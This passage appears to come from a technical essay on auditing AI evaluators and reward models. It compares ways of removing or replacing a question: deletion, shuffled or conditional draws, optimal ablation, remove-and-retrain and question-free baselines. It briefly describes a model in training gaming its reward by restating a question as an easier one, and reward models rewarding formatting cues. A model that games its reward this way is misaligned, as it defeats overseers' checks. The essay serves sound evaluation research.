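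All five methods remove the same amount of the original text, so Hase and colleagues attribute differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the resulting inputs are. The attention mask and the MASK token lowered accuracy the least. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best method by up to 1.6 points for BERT and up to 5.5 points for RoBERTa. On SST-2, plain deletion was up to 4.7 points worse than the attention mask for RoBERTa, and the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the MASK token for BERT. Marginalisation was often more than 10 points behind the best method.

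The poor result for marginalisation is surprising, since it is the only one of the five methods that gives the classifier ordinary text. An uneven comparison may be part of the explanation. Hase and colleagues took a majority vote over ten random removals per example for the other methods, but used only one removal for marginalisation because it was so slow. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how familiar the text is to the classifier. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull", the sentence is normal, but a classifier that calls it negative is marked wrong if the original review was positive.

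It is hard to say how large these effects would be for an evaluator. In later experiments, Hase and colleagues used datasets that pair a document with a query, and they never removed any of the query because, they reasoned, it tells the model how to process the document. The question in an evaluator's input guides processing in much the same way, but auditors usually delete it.

### Counterfactual training

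Hase and colleagues prefer to change the model through what they call counterfactual training. They add a second copy of every training example that has the same label but keeps only 5% to 50% of the tokens, so that ablated inputs resemble the training data. This improved accuracy on ablated inputs by as much as 22.9 points and almost erased the differences between the replacement methods. Accuracy on intact inputs fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets.

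Counterfactual training also changed how important the removed words appeared to be. Comprehensiveness is the drop in a model's confidence when the words an explanation marks as important are removed. With explanations found by random search, comprehensiveness was lower for the counterfactually trained models on every dataset. The largest drop was on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, where it fell from 55.8 to 31.6 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that when ablated inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find some set of words whose removal pushes its confidence to an extreme.

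The 24-point fall shows that such scores are sensitive to whether the model has seen ablated inputs. It doesn't show how much of the original 56 points was an artefact of distribution shift, because the two figures come from different models. As the authors themselves object, a differently trained model may use its input differently. For instance, training on scraps of text may teach a model to work from whatever words remain, so that each word really does matter less.

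This kind of training should help an evaluator. Suppose developers train it on some examples with the question blanked out and the correctness label unchanged. For a blank, the score that minimizes the usual loss is the share of such responses that are correct, which is the average $r_0(y)$ from the previous section. If the evaluator also scores intact inputs accurately, its average score over the questions that accompany $y$ in training, $\bar r(y)$, is the same number. The blank term is then zero, and deletion measures only the content term.

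Brocki and Chung (2023), in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*, did something similar for images. To compare methods for scoring the importance of pixels, they blacked out random pixels and squares during training. They tested two versions of one method on Food101, a set of food photographs. The version that records whether a pixel counts for or against the prediction scored 11.6 on their measure of faithfulness, and the version that ignores this scored 22.6. After training with the blacked-out images, the scores were 67.7 and 29.4, so the order reversed, much as it can for evaluators A and B. This training lowered accuracy by 2.0 points on Food101 and 1.5 on the larger ImageNet dataset.

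### Missingness bias

Researchers on image models call the systematic part of this problem missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out patches of photographs. The predictions of ResNet-50, an older kind of image classifier, shifted towards classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "maze" because it was responding to the pattern of black squares. When they removed the patches that an explanation ranked as most important, predictions flipped about as quickly for random explanations as for real ones.

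A vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of patches, had much less trouble when Jain and colleagues simply dropped patches. This result doesn't carry over directly to deleting text, even though most current evaluators are also transformers. Each remaining patch keeps its original position, so dropping patches is more like the attention mask in the comparison above than like plain deletion, after which the remaining words move up to fill the gap.

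The concern also applies to newer language models. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that removing tokens entirely can create off-distribution inputs for models of the kind that now generate text, and *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) adds that results depend on how one removes them. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, tested the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the base of two of the reward models that Xu and colleagues studied. They gave it medical exam questions and replaced up to 90% of the words with a meaningless string. Following earlier work, they define missingness bias by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes move:

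$$\text{bias} = \sum_c p'_c \,\ln\frac{p'_c}{p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the share of intact inputs that the model assigns to class $c$, and $p'_c$ is the share of ablated inputs.

An auditor could compute this for an evaluator's "correct" and "incorrect" verdicts, but a positive value would not prove that anything is wrong. Suppose 80% of a set of responses are correct, and nobody could tell the correct ones from the incorrect ones without the questions. With the questions deleted, an ideal evaluator should give every response 0.8. If a score above 0.5 counts as "correct", the share of "correct" verdicts rises from 80% to 100% and the bias is $\ln(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. Comparing average scores would avoid this false alarm, because the average stays at 0.8.

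Sridhar and colleagues reduce the bias without retraining the model. They fit a linear correction to its outputs on ablated inputs to match its predictions on the intact ones, and they conclude that the bias is often superficial. For classifiers with several classes, this correction often worked as well as more demanding remedies. It would do less for an evaluator that returns a single number. A linear correction with a positive slope can shift and rescale the scores on ablated inputs, but it can't change their order, so rank correlations and best-of-N results would not change.

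### How newer models respond to a missing field

The evidence on more recent models comes from tests with missing images or missing exam questions, so it applies only indirectly to evaluators, but it suggests that behaviour like A's is common. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, 200 questions about images without supplying the images. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. When given extra instructions like those often included in benchmark prompts, most of them did so 90% to 100% of the time. Four models also kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks without the images.

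A model may be basing its reasoning on images even if its answers to some type of question have much the same distribution with and without them, though Asadi and colleagues suggest that this is impossible by definition. Suppose that half of a set of scans show a tumour, and a model reads every scan correctly. If it also answers "tumour" half the time when there is no scan, the two distributions are identical, even though its answers depend entirely on the scans when it has them.

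How the prompt presents the missing input also matters. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy was lower on all three benchmarks than when they didn't mention the missing image. A judge may therefore give different values of $r(\varnothing,y)$ for an empty question field and for a note that the question is unavailable, so the same deletion could produce different score changes.

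Models fill in missing text too. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them did well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of grade-school science questions. In their written reasoning, the models often guessed the missing question and then answered it. On the science set, these guesses matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time when the final answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, and Balepur and colleagues treat it as soft evidence. A full solution to a maths problem reveals far more about its question than four short options do.

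Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, offer an explanation. Ordinary training never includes an absent image, so the loss doesn't depend on what the model does with one. They suppose that the model then averages its answers over the images that would be likely for the question, and that this roughly amounts to answering about the most likely image. For an evaluator, averaging over likely questions would give a blank term of zero. If it instead filled in the most likely question, it would score the misreading as though each box held 8 pencils, because the response says "4 × 8", and would give it a high score, as evaluator A does. The hypothesis is plausible, but Ahmed and colleagues did not observe the filling-in directly.

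There is also evidence for reactions like B's, where the form of the input changes the score. *reWordBench* (2025) tests reward models on rewritten inputs, and *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) reports that the benchmark's 28 transformations, most of them designed to preserve meaning, cause large drops in accuracy even when the edits are minor. Judges that reason before they answer may react differently. According to *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a question lacked a necessary premise. Their reasoning often identified the gap early, but they were slow to report it and kept returning to the question. If a judge did this when the question was blank, the change in its reasoning could change its verdict.

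Familiarity with blank inputs would not be enough to make deletion a clean test, because the score change also depends on how the evaluator was trained to respond to them. Ahmed and colleagues trained models on blank and wrong images with instructions to decline as the target. Across 15 training runs, the share of such inputs that the models answered as if they had the right image fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models also declined some questions that came with the right image, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four seeds of the same model. This training suits a model that should report missing evidence, but an evaluator similarly trained to give a low score whenever the question is missing would show a large score change whenever the question was deleted from a well-answered example, even if it never used the content of the questions it received. Counterfactual training, which keeps the original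 label, instead pushes the blank score towards the average over real questions. Both kinds of training make blank inputs equally familiar, but the blank term is large after the first and close to zero after the second.

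## Choosing what replaces the removed text

An auditor can compare the original score with the score the evaluator gives when the question is left blank, replaced with a different question, or replaced with a note that it is unavailable. Hase and colleagues point out that calling part of an input important only makes sense in comparison with an input that has something else in its place. An ablation therefore measures a difference from some reference. A well-chosen reference might avoid the blank term without retraining the evaluator.

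For the question, the effect is $r(x,y)$ minus one of these references:

- A constant $c$, the same for every example: $r(c,y)$.
- A marginal draw, which takes a question at random from all the questions, whatever the response: $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim p(x)}[r(X',y)]$.
- A conditional draw, which takes a question that could have produced this response, with probability equal to its share among the questions that do: $\mathbb{E}_{X' \sim p(x \mid y)}[r(X',y)]$.
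- The optimal constant, which changes the evaluator's scores as little as possible on average: $r(a^*,y)$ with $a^* = \arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\,L\big(r(a,Y),\, r(X,Y)\big)$, where the loss $L$ measures the distance between the two scores.

Deleting the question replaces it with an empty constant. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also used a constant when they replaced every prompt with the same generic instruction. Xu and colleagues shuffled the questions and Singh and colleagues substituted wrong problems, so both used marginal draws. The average $\bar r(y)$ in the previous section uses conditional draws.

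### Marginal or conditional?

Researchers have argued about marginal and conditional draws for years, mostly in connection with Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Applied to a model, the parts of the input are the members and the output is the earnings. Each part gets the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the team could assemble. With only a question and a response, the question's share is

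$$\phi_x = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{x\}) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(\{x,y\}) - v(\{y\})\big]$$

where $v$ is the average score when only the listed parts are fixed. The dispute is about how to average over the other parts.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal draws. They distinguish the features of the real object from the values fed into the algorithm. In the world, a question causes its response, but inside the computer both are inputs that jointly cause the score, and an auditor can set either one without changing the other. Observing a response tells us something about the question, but setting the response does not, so the causal effect of setting it involves the marginal average. On this view, it doesn't matter that some of the combinations would never occur. The popular SHAP software was designed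 to estimate conditional averages and used marginal ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal averages are the right quantity to use.

They show with a small example that conditional draws can give credit to an input that the model never uses. Here is a version for evaluators. Half of the questions are easy and half are hard. Responses to easy questions are always tidy, and responses to hard ones never are. The evaluator gives 1 to tidy responses and 0 to untidy ones, without reading the question. For an easy question with a tidy response, conditional averaging gives $v(\varnothing) = 0.5$ and $v(\{x\}) = 1$, because an easy question implies a tidy response. The question's Shapley value is then $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 1) = 0.25$. With marginal draws $v(\{x\})$ stays at 0.5 and the question gets zero, which seems clearly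 right if the audit is about what the evaluator reads. (Replacing only the question, as most audits do, gives zero either way. The spurious credit comes from the term in which the response is missing.)

The opposing argument is that marginal draws create odd combinations of features, which test how a model extrapolates. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) criticises permutation importance, which shuffles one feature across examples and so draws it from its marginal distribution. Its example is a model whose inputs include sex and pregnancy, where shuffling produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives a similar example from census data, a "husband" who has never married.

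Hooker and Mentch simulated data from a known linear formula with ten features. Five had a coefficient of 1, and two of those five had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. When importance was measured by shuffling, these two ranked above the other three in random forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regressions on the same data kept the correct order. So marginal draws are harmless if the model extrapolates sensibly, but flexible models may not, and the results are then misleading. This weakens the numerical evidence of Janzing and colleagues, who found marginal draws more accurate but tested only linear models, whereas AI evaluators are highly nonlinear.

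Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, make the same objection and add that marginal draws can hide what information a model uses. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. With marginal draws, the Shapley value for sex in the fine-tuned version was zero, though that version had presumably learned to get much the same information from other features. Conditional draws gave similar explanations for both versions.

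Their other main test used artificial data with 20 features, in which the first five features of every outlier broke the pattern of the rest. A detector found the outliers with 100% accuracy. Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those five features received the five largest values. With marginal draws, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest, because mixing features from different examples had created new outliers. Conditional draws did far better. This is a concern for anyone who audits an evaluator with marginal draws, because an evaluator that checks whether a response fits its question is a kind of outlier detector. Most real pairs fit, so mismatched pairs are outliers, and randomly drawn questions would produce almost nothing but mismatches.

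Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional draws depends on the explanation's purpose. Someone refused a loan wants to know how the bank's model works, so the explanation should be true to the model, which calls for marginal draws. A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares little about any one model and wants an explanation that is true to the data, which calls for conditional draws. In the loan case, they set each applicant's highest-ranked features to the average, and predicted default risk fell much further when the features were ranked using marginal draws. In the gene case, 40 of 1,000 genes determined a simulated response, and ranking with conditional draws recovered more of them.

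The distinction is helpful, but the loan result was close to inevitable because the loan model was a logistic regression. For that kind of model, the marginal Shapley value is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is also what setting the feature to its average removes. The result therefore doesn't show that marginal draws are safe for a flexible model. An audit of a particular evaluator should be true to the model, so Chen and colleagues would presumably recommend marginal draws, but the extrapolation problem would remain.

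Researchers still disagree about when to use marginal or conditional draws. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) largely agrees with Chen and colleagues that marginal draws suit debugging and conditional draws suit predictive importance. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of widely used software default to marginal draws. But Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call unrestricted shuffling flawed because it makes models extrapolate. Their remedies use each feature's quantiles to keep shuffled values close to the original data, so they need numerical features and have no obvious equivalent for questions.

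### What each choice costs on a grader

Suppose a correct response to the pencil problem restates the question: "Each box holds 6 pencils. 4 × 6 = 24. 24 − 5 = 19. The answer is 19." The auditor has a pool of 1,000 equally common questions: the original, the version with 8 pencils per box, and 998 unrelated problems. Evaluator A from the previous section gives 0.9 if the response fits the question, 0.1 if it doesn't, and 0.85 if the question is blank. Evaluator B, from the same section, gives 0.9 under any question and 0.4 under a blank. A new evaluator, C, checks only the topic. It gives any response about pencils 0.9 under either pencil problem, 0.1 under an unrelated problem, and 0.85 under a blank.

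This is how far the response's score falls, on average, with each replacement for the original question:

| Replacement | A (checks the content) | B (ignores the question) | C (checks the topic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Marginal draw | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Conditional draw, generator never misreads | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional draw, 2% misreadings | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Either pencil problem, equally likely | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

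Marginal draws correctly single out B. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a general result of this kind, for an index that averages squared changes:

$$\tau' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(X',Y) - r(X,Y))^2\big]$$

With $X'$ drawn independently of $Y$, this is zero if and only if the model does not depend on the question. But marginal draws can't distinguish A from C, because 998 of the 1,000 questions are about something else, and an evaluator can notice that without doing any mathematics. Singh and colleagues used wrong problems as replacements, which left the same doubt about how carefully their evaluator reads.

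The extrapolation objection also applies to mismatched questions and solutions. It is unclear what a model should predict for a pregnant man, but a solution about pencils clearly deserves a low score when the question is about trains. The pair may still be off-distribution, since a generator rarely answers a completely different question. An evaluator that scores such a pair highly has made a real mistake, but perhaps one it would not make on the wrong answers it normally sees.

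Conditional draws fail in the opposite way, by understating how much the evaluator depends on the question. If the generator never misreads a box size, the response above can only have come from the original question. Every conditional draw then returns that question, and the measured effect is zero even if the evaluator depends heavily on it. If the generator sometimes misreads the size, 2% of responses like this one might come from the version with 8 pencils. The conditional average for A is then 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.884, and the effect is 0.016. An auditor could easily mistake such a small effect for noise and conclude that A's score doesn't depend on the question.

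Statisticians know this effect well. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model the conditional importance of a feature is proportional to the variance that remains once the other features are known. For two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.9, 19% of the variance remains, so each feature has only 19% of the importance it would have under shuffling. The effect also applies to the variance of the score over realistic questions, a measure that looked reasonable in the previous section. For a given response, $\tau'$ equals that variance if $X'$ is a conditional draw, and for A it is 0.98 × 0.02 × 0.8², or about 0.013.

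Frye and colleagues would probably not regard the zero as a mistake. They describe conditional Shapley values as reflecting a model's dependence on the information in a feature rather than on the feature itself. If the response contains the whole question, the question field adds no information. Suppose the generator never misreads the question, and another evaluator reads the question only from the restatement. It would give every real pair the same score as A, and conditional draws would treat the two as identical. If the evaluator only ever scores pairs like those, the difference doesn't matter in practice.

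However, the distribution an evaluator faces often changes. Reinforcement learning changes which responses follow which questions, and a model in training might discover that it can restate the question as an easier problem and solve that instead. Evaluator A would mark this response down, while the evaluator that trusts the restatement would reward it. An audit using conditional draws from before the training would have shown no difference between the two evaluators. I think this is the strongest reason not to rely on conditional draws alone when auditing an evaluator that will supply a training reward.

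The last row of the table is a compromise. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) proposes setting features independently, as Janzing and colleagues recommend, but evaluating the model only on realistic inputs. For the pencil response, this means drawing from the whole pool and discarding the 998 questions that clearly don't belong. A then shows an effect of 0.40 and C shows none, so this is the only replacement in the table that clearly separates them. However, the auditor must judge which inputs are realistic. If the generator never misreads, a filter that accepts only pairs that already occur would reject the version with 8 pencils, and the effect would be zero again. The filter therefore has to admit pairs that could plausibly occur. Conditional draws are also difficult in practice, because someone must estimate which questions could have led to a response, for instance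 by weighting each question by how likely it makes that response.

### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, instead look for the best constant to replace the output of an internal component of a model, such as an attention head (a unit that moves information between positions in the text). They ask how well the model could have performed without that component, and distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes the information the component carried. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that never arose in training.

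Removing a component's information can affect the loss very differently from replacing it with information from another input. Consider a classifier with two possible inputs that is certain of label 1 on one and label 2 on the other, and relies on a single component to tell them apart. If the component's information disappears, the sensible output is 50% for each label, and the loss (the natural logarithm of one over the probability of the original label) is about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label and the loss is infinite.

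The optimal constant minimizes spoofing. No replacement that is independent of the input can have a lower expected loss, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average over constants, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. Li and Janson therefore attribute any loss above the optimum to spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from setting the component to zero, 33.0% of the loss from using its mean and 17.7% of the loss from using its value on a random other input. If they are right, spoofing caused most of the loss that the standard methods measured here.

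In the earlier example, evaluator A scores the correct response without the restatement. If the two pencil problems are equally common and $L$ is the squared difference in score, a blank has an average loss of 0.2825, because it changes the score by 0.05 under one problem and 0.75 under the other. A replacement that made A give 0.5 would have a loss of only 0.16. The excess of 0.1225 is the square of the blank term, −0.35, so spoofing and the blank term are the same thing here. A random draw from the two problems has a loss of 0.32, which is worse than the blank. For evaluator B, any ordinary question gives a loss of zero. Optimal ablation would thus put A and B in the right order, if someone could find the constant.

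Finding the replacement that gives the lowest loss is much easier inside a model than in text. An internal component outputs a list of numbers, which Li and Janson can adjust gradually until the loss stops falling. A search over strings of words might well end in gibberish that happens to produce middling scores. There may also be no text that makes A give 0.5. Li and Janson acknowledge a similar limit, since a component that normally carries exact information may have no value that represents uncertainty between inputs. An auditor with access to the evaluator's weights could instead optimise the numbers that represent the question's words, though the result would not correspond to any readable question. Li and Janson did something similar when they replaced the subject of factual sentences, such as "The Eiffel Tower", with an optimised constant.

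Realism also matters less inside a model. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any intervention produces a combination of values that never occurs naturally. There is therefore little reason to require a natural one. Questions do have realistic alternatives, so using an optimised constant instead sacrifices realism that could have been kept.

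Newer comparisons confirm that the replacement matters but do not show that the optimal constant is best. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of finding circuits, the parts of a model that carry out a particular task. On GPT-2 small and the same type of sentence, circuits found with values from a matched alternative input had an error of 0.03, against 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. Mueller and colleagues expected this because they also used matched inputs to evaluate the circuits. The advantage disappeared when they trained a model to contain a known circuit. The same search method then scored 0.73 with matched inputs, 0.78 with means and 0.77 with optimal constants, where 1 is perfect. A circuit found with one replacement can also fail when tested with another. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found circuits using values from altered prompts, and two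 of those circuits had an accuracy of 0.00 when means replaced those values.

Redundancy would remain a problem even if the search were perfect. If responses restate their questions and misreadings are rare, a constant that makes A give about 0.88 to every such response would reproduce its scores almost perfectly. The loss would be about 0.013. Optimal ablation would then correctly show that A could do nearly as well without the question, even though A reads the question every time.

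## Retraining without the part, and training for missing parts

All the replacements in the previous section put something else where the question was and leave the evaluator unchanged. An auditor can instead train a model to handle missing questions, either by training a new model that never sees a question or by training the evaluator further on some inputs without questions. However, a new model's accuracy describes the data rather than the evaluator, and further training may change how the evaluator uses the questions it gets.

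### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a method called remove and retrain (ROAR) for comparing explanations of image classifiers. The explanations score each pixel by how much it mattered to the classification. The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier on intact images, and use the explanation method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
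2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels (say, the top 50%) with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the modified training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the modified test images.

If the explanations identify the pixels that matter, the new classifier should do worse than one trained on images with the same number of pixels removed at random. Three popular explanation methods failed this test on all three datasets Hooker and colleagues tried.

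The best-known result comes from removing random pixels from ImageNet photographs. A ResNet-50 classifier trained on clean photographs gets 76.68% of clean photographs right, but only 0.5% once 90% of the pixels are removed. A classifier trained on photographs with 90% of their pixels removed gets 63.53% of such photographs right. So at most 13 points of the 76-point fall are due to information missing from the remaining pixels. The rest comes from testing the first classifier on images unlike any in its training data.

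Hooker and colleagues also tested the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carry information about the label:

$$\mathbf{x} = \frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10} + \mathbf{d}\eta + \frac{\boldsymbol{\epsilon}}{10}, \qquad y = (z > 0)$$

Here $z$ determines the label and affects only the four features where $\mathbf{a}$ is nonzero, $\eta$ is noise shared by all 16 features, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is separate noise for each. They fitted a linear model by least squares and then removed features in the worst possible order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would under a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

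Hooker and colleagues conclude that deletion without retraining made a completely wrong ranking look informative. I don't think that is quite right. The shared noise in the four informative features is about ten times larger than the signal. The other 12 features contain the same noise, so least squares gives them weights that help to subtract it. The fitted model therefore does use them, and its predictions get worse when they are removed. A model trained on only the four informative features doesn't need the other 12, because it can cancel the noise by comparing the four with each other. Deletion therefore did show which features the fitted model uses, although the results also reflected its reaction to strange inputs. Retraining tested whether a model could predict well without those features.

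### What a new model can show about the old one

Suppose the versions of the pencil problem with 6 and 8 pencils per box are equally common, and each comes equally often with the answers 19 and 27. Evaluator A, which checks the response against the question, is always right. Evaluator B, which ignores the question, is right half the time, and so is a new model trained without questions. The difference between the 100% accuracy possible with the questions and the 50% possible without them shows that the questions carry information that the responses lack, but it would be the same whichever evaluator the auditor wanted to study. In ROAR, the original model at least determines which pixels to remove, but if the auditor removes the question from every example, the original evaluator plays no part in the test.

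Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the original one, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. This is fairly plausible when the inputs were chosen using an explanation of that model, but B shows that it can fail when the auditor chose the part. If accuracy doesn't fall, they suggest that either the original model didn't use the inputs or other inputs contain the same information. Such redundancy is common in evaluators' inputs because solutions often restate the question.

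To detect redundancy, Hooker and colleagues remove larger and larger fractions of the input and look for a sudden fall in accuracy. An auditor of evaluators could train one model without the question, one without the restatement and one without either. If accuracy falls only when both are missing, the question and the restatement contain the same information. But this doesn't show which one the original evaluator uses.

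Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* that the presence of features ROAR leaves in an image can reveal the label. Explanation methods often give negative scores to features that count against the predicted class, and these features stay in the image because ROAR removes the highest-scoring features first.

This could happen with an evaluator that treats the word "therefore" as a sign of correctness. Suppose the word appears in 60 of 100 correct solutions and 40 of 100 incorrect ones. A model that saw only whether the word was present could get 60% of the verdicts right. An explanation method then scores each word by its contribution to the verdict. If the verdicts are right, "therefore" gets a positive score in correct solutions, where the auditor removes it, and a negative score in incorrect ones, where it stays. The word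 now appears only in incorrect solutions in the new training data. A model that calls a solution incorrect if it contains "therefore" and correct otherwise is right 70% of the time, so removing the word where it was scored as important has made it more informative.

Cai and colleagues suggest ranking features by the absolute value of their scores, or keeping the highest-scoring features and removing everything else. They call the second option keep and retrain, and a good explanation should keep accuracy high under it. They also propose a version that takes less compute, which fine-tunes the original model on the reduced inputs instead of training a new one. The version that takes the least compute changes only the classification head, the final layer that turns the model's internal features into a prediction. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the passes through it, this version is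 about 100 times faster than full retraining, and it leaves most of the original model unchanged.

In their experiments on three small image datasets, with 90% of each image removed, all three explanation methods looked worse than random under ROAR. Under their new test, which keeps the highest-scoring features, integrated gradients came first on every dataset, as its theory had led them to expect. This is weak support for the test, because a test of explanations should be able to contradict the theory behind them. It later did so on a newer type of network, where integrated gradients did no better than random. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the highest-scoring pixels, and found that this hardly distinguished between explanation methods.

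Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, criticise the method using a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. It says that altering a signal without looking at its source can't add information about the source. So blurring a map of pixel scores can't make it more informative about the model. Yet blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons, and another simple filter improved it in 74, probably because ROAR removes pixels in patches when it follows a blurred map. The shape of the removed area affects accuracy even when it is unrelated to the model. On a set of bird photographs, a model trained with half of the pixels missing at random still got 71% right, against 28% when the missing half was a single rectangle.

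Song and colleagues also give a small example in which a better explanation scores worse under ROAR. The input is two fair coins, the label is the result of the first, and the model uses only the second. A faithful explanation names the second coin, so ROAR removes it, and a retrained model gets every label right from the first coin. An explanation that always names the first coin is wrong about the original model, but removing that coin reduces accuracy to 50%, so it scores much better. The same problem arises with an evaluator that ignores an informative question.

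### Partial-input baselines

The partial-input baselines from the first section apply the same design to text, except that they remove the same part from every training and test example, so the gap itself can't reveal the label. This protection disappears if what gets removed depends on the label. If an auditor deleted the first wrong step from every solution, only the wrong solutions would have gaps, and a new model might learn to look for the gaps.

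A dataset may contain shortcuts even when such a baseline fails, as Feng and colleagues showed with their code words. They also found a shortcut in SNLI itself. Their hypothesis-only model was right 70.1% of the time, and adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6%. The model given this noun solved 15% of the examples that the hypothesis-only model got wrong. One was "The young boy is crying", whose premise described a boy smiling at a camera. Given the word "camera", the model correctly labelled it a contradiction, presumably because people in photographs with cameras are usually smiling.

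An auditor could do something similar for a mathematics evaluator by training a model on only the response and a list of the numbers in the question. If that model did almost as well as one trained on full questions, matching numbers would improve scores on the data more than understanding the problem would.

A successful baseline is equally weak evidence that the full model ignores context. Srikanth and Rudinger tested models on 600 examples with edited contexts. Half were the SNLI examples described in the first section, and half came from a related task in which the model decides whether an extra sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. On the related task, a model that saw only the extra sentence was right 65% of the time, and the full model 82%. When they edited the hypotheses to reverse the labels, the full model was right on 76% of the examples in one direction and 75% in the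 other. Across both tasks, it followed about three-quarters of the edits. They conclude that a strong baseline shows that a full model *might* be ignoring context, but not that it is.

There is one inference from a baseline to a particular model that does seem sound. A model that ignores $x$ is just another function of $y$, so it can't beat the best possible model that sees only $y$:

$$\text{accuracy}(r) > \max_g\, \text{accuracy}(g) \;\Rightarrow\; r \text{ depends on } x$$

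where $g$ ranges over all models that see only $y$. Nobody knows this maximum exactly, because a better baseline might always turn up. On SNLI, however, three hypothesis-only models of different designs reached 67%, 70% and 70%, so a full model with 91% is almost certainly using the premise. How well it understands the premise is another matter, since Feng and colleagues' single noun also raised accuracy.

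### Evaluators trained without the question

The same approach could show how far preference data require an evaluator to read the question. Any score can be written as a sum of three terms:

$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + c(x,y)$$

where $a$ depends only on the question, $b$ only on the response, and $c$ on how well the two fit together. As the first section explained, $a(x)$ cancels when a reward model learns from preferences, so one trained without questions lacks only $c(x,y)$.

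Suppose each preference pair consists of a correct and an incorrect response to one of the two pencil problems. In 80% of the pairs the incorrect response is a slip, and in 20% it is a misreading. If the two problems are equally common, a model without the question can spot all the slips but has to guess about the misreadings, so it can get at most 80% + 10% = 90% right. An evaluator that gets 97% of the same pairs right must be using the question. An evaluator that gets 90% might be ignoring the question, or might be using it but making arithmetic mistakes. Comparing the evaluator with the model without the question on the misreadings alone would be more informative.

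Some datasets contain patterns that would help such a model a lot. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the preferred answers to maths problems in RewardBench, a popular benchmark for reward models, are in a LaTeX box, while the rejected ones follow the heading "# Answer". A model that learned this rule could choose correctly without using the question or the mathematics. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that biased features are unevenly distributed between preferred and rejected responses in the training data of widely used reward models. In contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds that length, sentiment and similarity individually do little to separate preferred from rejected responses in a well-known Anthropic dataset. A good reason to train a model is that checking features one at a time could miss combinations the model would find.

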